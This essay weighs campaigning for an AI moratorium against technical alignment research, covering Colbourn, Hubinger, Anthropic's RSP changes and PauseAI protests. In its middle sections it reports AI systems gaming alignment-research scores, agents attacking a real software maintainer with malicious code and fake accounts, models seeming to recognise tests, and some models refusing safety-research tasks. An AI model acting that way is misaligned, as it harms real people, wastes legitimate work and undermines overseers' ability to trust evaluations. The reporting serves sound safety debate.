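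In *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, Michael Dickens (2026) argues that people could easily fail even without any such premise. He was responding to Evan Hubinger, who thinks developers are up to the challenge if alignment only requires training away bad behaviour that is easy to detect. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Pumps had never needed brakes, and Cugnot's vehicle, which had none, allegedly hit a wall. Developers might likewise align a model just below the dangerous level, scale it up, and find that their methods lack something only a superintelligence needs. They could also fail because they rushed to beat a competitor.

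Dickens has three worries about using AI to do alignment research: nobody knows how hard the problem is, nobody has tried the method before, and failure would kill everyone. Assuming that alignment is easy removes only the first worry. Yet Dickens's risk estimates are well below Colbourn's. Dickens guesses a 10% chance of extinction from misalignment if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence. In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, Dickens (2026) puts the overall risk on the present course at 25% or more.

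The steam-engine argument depends on a sharp change between the last safe model and the first dangerous one. Vasco Grilo objected in the comments that technology has historically developed gradually and under the influence of human values. Dickens replied that superintelligence would be more autonomous than any earlier technology. In Colbourn's 2023 thread, David Johnston put the chance of avoiding a sudden loss of control at about 65%. Colbourn answered that the leaps between GPT generations were already big enough to cause such a loss.

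Companies may also choose not to use their AIs for alignment research. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment*, a forum essay, points out that companies already employ many human researchers and put most of them on making AI more capable. A commenter replies that a company that keeps 5% of its resources on alignment will still get much more alignment research as its AIs improve, and that shortages of computing power may slow capabilities work more than alignment work.

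Another forum essay, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, forecasts that most capabilities research will speed up tenfold before most safety research does. Its author scored five areas of capabilities research and five of safety research on how easily AI could speed them up, using seven factors such as the quality of feedback and the need for computing power. Capabilities averaged 6.45 out of 10 and safety 5.21. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04, because it depends on insight and progress is hard to verify. That is a problem for anyone who needs a watertight solution. The scores are rough, since the author spent about a week on the project and combined personal judgements with ratings from three chatbots.

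The author counted the length of research tasks as roughly neutral between alignment and capabilities research, but a commenter expected it to hold back capabilities research much more, because once AIs do well on week-long tasks, developers will need week-long tests to tell whether a new one is better, while much alignment work could still proceed in short steps. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), told Tom Reed in a June 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast that theoretical work might be unusually easy to automate, because models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and verify proofs.

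### What happened when people tried it

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a direct test, in which a strong model had to be trained using only a weaker model as its teacher. This setup stands in for people supervising an AI cleverer than they are. A score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means the student reaches its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Copies of Claude, working for five more days at a cost of about $18,000, reached 0.97.

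The copies also cheated. Anthropic's technical write-up reports that they found ways to raise their scores that the researchers had not anticipated. The company concludes that AI can already do research whose outcome can be scored, and that the hard part is now designing scores worth pursuing. The cheating supports some of Colbourn's worry, although people noticed it in this case. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method did not carry over to a production model.

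Anthropic's follow-up, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, found better transfer. It reports that Claude, working autonomously, trained models to reduce common faults such as deception, flattery and weakness to jailbreaks. Its best method against deception beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. That is a modest increase in size, and nobody knows whether the method would work on a model that understands the tests better than the people who wrote them. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

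AISI has tested whether AI assistants sabotage alignment research, which would make them useless for it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four frontier models, though some Claude models often refused the tasks. This is encouraging about current assistants, but it is little evidence about an AI capable of hiding sabotage from its examiners.

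Almost four months later AISI had a much worse result. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in a cyber test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in July. The agents had open internet access, and some safety filters were switched off. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, AISI replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. Colbourn expects this kind of failure, in which a model can recognise harm and cause it anyway, but in this case people could still stop the system.

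Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. Their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may be due to the models recognising the test.

Irving thinks the companies' mixture of character training, AI-assisted supervision and close monitoring could work, but told Reed that nobody has a strong argument that it will. All the evidence comes from models below superintelligence, and Irving expects a "phase shift" when models surpass their human supervisors. At DeepMind, Irving saw a small version of this with a chatbot called Sparrow, which learned to avoid racism when answering factual questions. When the team then trained it to write poetry, it would write horribly racist poems. The team could change the data or the algorithm and try again, but there might be no second attempt after a serious enough failure in a superintelligence.

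## Should money and careers go to a halt before technical research?

In his May 2023 call for a moratorium, Colbourn argued that without a halt, people new to alignment research would not have time to become useful. He told them to consider switching to advocacy unless they were geniuses or had significant new insights into the problem. He wanted established researchers to speak publicly and add their names to calls for a pause. He also suggested that technical people draft regulations, since he knew of basically one paper on how a pause would work. He asked people who earn or invest in order to give to consider joining him in selling a significant part of their assets. He urged everyone else in EA to put all their effort into getting a pause and then return to what they were doing before.

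Colbourn thinks technical research can be useful, but he wants a halt first so that it has time to produce results. In October 2023 he estimated that a halt could last at least five years before researchers came close to running out of useful safety work. He has since gone further with Anthropic's staff, urging all of them to quit, make a public statement about it and sell their shares, before the company goes public if they can. He sees little point in having millions to donate if everyone is about to die.

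### What he has paid for

In *Apply to CEEALAR to do AGI moratorium work* (July 2023), Colbourn offered campaigners free accommodation, food and a stipend at the charity's hotel. They could organise protests and petitions or draft policy, but charity law barred them from singling out parties or politicians for criticism. He reasoned that preventing extinction counted as "saving of lives", a charitable purpose under British law.

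By January 2024 Colbourn had given more than $150,000 to efforts to slow AI, mostly as seed money for individuals and very new projects. He then looked for four to six donors who would each commit about $100,000 or more that year (*Funding circle aimed at slowing down AI*, Colbourn 2024). They would compare opportunities on a monthly call and donate separately. A reader later asked whether he had gone ahead with the circle, but the thread contains no answer.

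He also gave $180,000 to PauseAI's US and global organisations. Announcing the gift in *Greg Colbourn's Shortform*, he called such efforts "pretty much the only way" to survive the next five to ten years. One supporter objected that humanity needed more of everything, including technical work. Colbourn admitted to being too hyperbolic for the forum but still thought the claim about 80% likely to be true. He assigned the other 20% to longer timelines and dumb luck, with no separate share for technical research.

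His latest project is a 12-bedroom house next door to CEEALAR. *Pause House, Blackpool* (Colbourn, 2025) offers free lodging and vegan food, plus £50 a week for those who need it, to people who spend at least 20 hours a week campaigning for a pause or raising public awareness. Colbourn suggests that they brief politicians, make videos or hand out flyers on the promenade. Residents with an income pay £20 a day, roughly what their stay costs him. At those rates, a resident on the stipend costs about £190 a week excluding the building, or £9.50 per required hour, which is good value if the campaign can work.

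### Hubinger's alternative

Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of doom at about 80%, thinks demanding a global stop won't work. He would rather campaign for responsible scaling policies (RSPs) that governments enforce, and he told Colbourn that the October post had left out this better option.

The next day, Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (evhub, 2023) explained how this could work. Companies first promise to make scaling depend on tests, and governments then turn the promises into law. Hubinger thought researchers could already reliably test what a model can do, but did not yet know how to test what it would choose to do. He therefore argued that the policies should explicitly leave blank the safety test for a model capable of taking over. No company could scale past that point until somebody learned to read a model's internals well enough to write that test.

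A commenter, Akash, asked whether a dangerous test result should stop every company or only the one that got it. Hubinger said only the leading company would have to stop at first. If it could show that it understood its model, it would continue ahead of its rivals until the next test. If it could not, its rivals would catch up and get stuck at the same point. That outcome is a halt, at least wherever the law applies.

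Hubinger expected politicians and companies to accept this more readily than a stop, because they would be giving up possible future profits rather than present ones. He also thought early victories would make later ones easier. He called pause advocacy "nebulous", which is a little unfair to Colbourn, who had called in May for no models larger than GPT-4. Hubinger even advised people who wanted a permanent stop to ask for thresholds that nobody could meet.

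Hubinger disclosed that he worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its RSP. He now heads its alignment stress-testing team and says that his posts do not represent the company's views. Anthropic would benefit from any plan that lets it keep scaling for now, so readers have reason to check his argument carefully.

Colbourn had already called responsible scaling "basically an oxymoron" when AGI is so close. He told Hubinger that models had passed the point where scaling should stop. He was furious at the suggestion that companies did not know how to respond to calls for a pause. He answered that they could stop building bigger AIs and work out the details of restarting later. But he said he could support responsible scaling policies with impossible thresholds if the approach caught on. He and Hubinger therefore disagree more about where to set the threshold and what to demand first than about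 the kind of rule they would accept.

Other critics questioned whether the mechanism would work. David Krueger, an AI researcher, doubted that anyone could test capabilities reliably, because people keep finding new prompting techniques and tools that get more out of a finished model. Hubinger conceded that he had overstated the claim and suggested keeping the most capable models in-house, or sharing them only with a few partners whose tools the developer could test. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute warned that a company that pauses "until" it thinks things are safe faces the same competitive pressure that made it race.

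### What became of Anthropic's commitment

Aguirre's warning looks right in hindsight. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that in its first RSP, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The company dropped that unconditional commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

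Anthropic still promises to delay development in two cases. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make such a case, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, which is when Colbourn would most want the company to stop. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

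This weakens the voluntary half of Hubinger's plan, though he never said that voluntary promises would be enough. Anthropic says that outside bodies should probably judge developers' safety arguments. The governmental half has made some progress. GovAI says company frameworks like this one provided a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. But the two state laws mainly require developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, which is much weaker than forcing a company to stop scaling when it fails a test.

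Nine months after weakening its promise, Anthropic delayed a model. It put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that chief executive Dario Amodei may extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January. Eadicicco (2026) instead describes a pause in general releases in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company that pauses only its releases can keep building stronger models in private.

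Six weeks is not long in either case. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by about 20% in six weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors did not seem to mind. It would matter more if governments took up the proposals Amodei (2026) made at the same time in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz (2026) counts five principles for legislation in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, including evaluators embedded in companies and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He adds that OpenAI also wants to pace development. Hubinger could reasonably say in 2023 that companies would not know what to do with a call to slow down, but that is harder to say now.

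### Could governments act in time?

Colbourn proposed to Chris Leong that a halt start with the leading labs and the largest data centres, which would avoid the wait for a taboo to develop. But rival governments would still have to negotiate limits and agree to inspections. Colbourn cites the ban on CFCs as a precedent, but in 1974 chemists warned that these gases could destroy ozone, and governments did not sign the Montreal Protocol until 1987. On his timelines, a treaty that took 13 years would come far too late. He also pointed to the speed of the response to Covid, but admitted that this time governments would have to act before the deaths began.

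Enforcing a halt may be easier than negotiating one. In *One Year of PauseAI UK* (2026), Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI's British branch, relies on the small number of companies that make AI chips, as Colbourn does. The branch wants an international agency to decide when developers may build more powerful systems.

Robi Rahman's point about profit is harder to dismiss. Colbourn may be right that nobody would profit from an AGI that escapes control, but companies can profit from every model before it. Even a government that fully accepts his argument would face lobbying to allow one more model. Miller thinks that only deep public support can overcome the industry. In the thread under Colbourn's October post, a commenter called Odd anon cited a US poll from September 2023 in which 76% agreed that preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities should be an important policy goal.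 But people can agree with a pollster without giving anything up, so the result is weak evidence of how they would vote.

Some campaigners think people in AI safety are partly to blame for making a halt look infeasible. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author called Gabe complained that too many of them privately wanted AGI progress to stop but publicly endorsed only milder measures, which the two called lying. A commenter replied that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15. The accusation does not fit Hubinger, who published his 80% estimate and his reasons for thinking a stop unrealistic. Still, politicians will underestimate support for a halt if its supporters keep quiet.

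Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed an AI Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026, which the EA Forum lists under *AI moratorium*. The bill targets the facilities that Colbourn wants to control first, but only in the United States. By early December, Congress had passed neither a moratorium nor a limit on frontier training. Campaigners were still asking for an international treaty. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) describes plans for a Paris march on 14 November from the American embassy to the Chinese embassy to demand one.

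### One more campaigner or one more researcher?

Pursuing a halt might deserve more money than it gets, even if it is unlikely to succeed. In the thread under the May 2023 post, a commenter named Magnus asked Colbourn to compare what extra money and effort would achieve in different uses. Magnus was particularly worried about futures with suffering on a vast scale, and thought that work on fail-safe measures against them might do more good than trying to slow AI down. A campaign might also provoke a backlash from people who want to speed AI up.

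Colbourn replied that humanity had to pause unless researchers solved alignment in time under business as usual, which he thought highly unlikely. That explains why he wants a halt, but it does not answer Magnus. Even if a halt would be very valuable, pursuing one can be a poor use of additional money if that money hardly makes a halt more likely.

Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 10% chance of survival without a halt and a 60% chance with one. If *h* is the chance of a halt, the overall chance of survival is 0.6*h* + 0.1(1 − *h*), or 0.1 + 0.5*h*. Each percentage point added to the chance of a halt therefore adds half a percentage point to the chance of survival.

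If research helps only when there is no halt, it must raise the chance of survival in that case by 0.5/(1 − *h*) percentage points to do as much good, where *h* is the chance of a halt. This is about 0.53 points if *h* is 5% and one point if *h* is 50%. But Colbourn expects research to be useful during a halt too. If it raised the chance of survival equally with and without a halt, half a point would be enough.

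A high p(doom) makes a halt more valuable. For someone who puts survival at 90% without a halt and 95% with one, raising the chance of a halt by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by only 0.05 points, a tenth of the earlier 0.5. Hubinger is nearly as pessimistic as Colbourn. If survival without a halt is 20%, as Hubinger's estimate implies, and a halt would still raise it to 60%, the same extra point adds 0.4. The gap between 0.5 and 0.4 is too small to explain their disagreement, which is about how much a campaign can raise the chance of a halt.

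Suppose that spending $1 million on campaigning raises the chance of a halt from 5% to 5.01%, which adds 0.005 percentage points to the overall chance of survival. If spending the same money on research raises the chance of survival without a halt by 0.01 points, it adds 0.0095 points overall, more than the campaign does. But if the campaign is five times as effective as assumed here, it adds 0.025 points, far more than the research. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either effect.

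Short timelines limit what both technical research and campaigning for a halt can achieve. A student who starts a PhD now will contribute little if AGI arrives in three years, whereas a volunteer can start meeting politicians this month. This favours Colbourn's advice to newcomers, although the meetings will achieve little if a treaty takes ten years. His case for moving established researchers is weaker, since they can do useful work now. But in 2023 he asked them only to consider communicating more with the public and to sign calls for a pause, which would take little of their research time.

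### What the movement could do with more

Many AI safety leaders also want extra resources to go to work other than technical research. In the February 2026 survey of people attending a summit on existential risk, 58 respondents chose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and China–US relations ranked highest. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14. Because the question was about additional resources, respondents could value technical research highly and still think it had enough. Those who chose advocacy did not necessarily mean advocacy for a halt. One respondent wanted a separate category for a slowdown or pause and would have given it "much more".

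A critic of the survey said that the organisers had selected people with similar beliefs and highlighted memos by prominent members of the same circle. The critic guessed that the attendees represented perhaps 30% of thinking on AI safety. An organiser replied that attendees had soon determined by vote which memos got the most attention, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. Another commenter listed PauseAI's supporters as one of the distinct groups in the field. If the summit had too few of them, its sample may have understated support for a halt.

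The respondents broadly agreed in their memos that AI safety was short of talent, not money. PauseAI UK, however, was short of money. Its staff and activities cost about £100,000 a year, and in June Miller reported that it had no funding beyond the end of the month. In a later appeal, PauseAI UK said it had raised around £13,000 in two months and could last about three more if it kept spending to a minimum. A donor who agrees with Colbourn could make a large difference to a group that small.

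It has achieved a fair amount on that budget. More than 60 British politicians signed its open letter criticising Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments, after the company failed to give the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 2.5 Pro. A couple of months later, Google provided early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

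About 300 people joined the group's march through King's Cross in London in February 2026. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports the same peak figure and describes a very mixed crowd, many of whom were worried about data centres, water use or artists' livelihoods. The co-organiser, Pull the Plug, wants citizens' assemblies to decide how people develop AI. Colbourn had called for this kind of alliance in 2023, but it means the turnout overstates how many marchers want a global halt.

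Later protests were larger. In October, American activists held a nationwide protest for a freeze on rapid AI development, and KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered the protest outside OpenAI's headquarters. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that around 1,000 people joined PauseAI's London march on 21 November, while Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (2026) reports hundreds.

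Miller had estimated that attendance was doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, 300 people in February would become a little over 700 by late November. The movement is growing about as fast as he hoped, and possibly faster. He imagines a march of a million people that would force the prime minister into negotiations. Growing from 1,000 to a million takes ten doublings, which at seven months each would take until autumn 2032, four years after the end of Colbourn's window for AGI.

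Miller's scenario gets there sooner because a serious but survivable AI disaster suddenly frightens millions of people into joining. Colbourn also thought in 2023 that governments would probably not act until people had died. But he refused to make waiting for a disaster the plan, because the first one might be impossible to stop.
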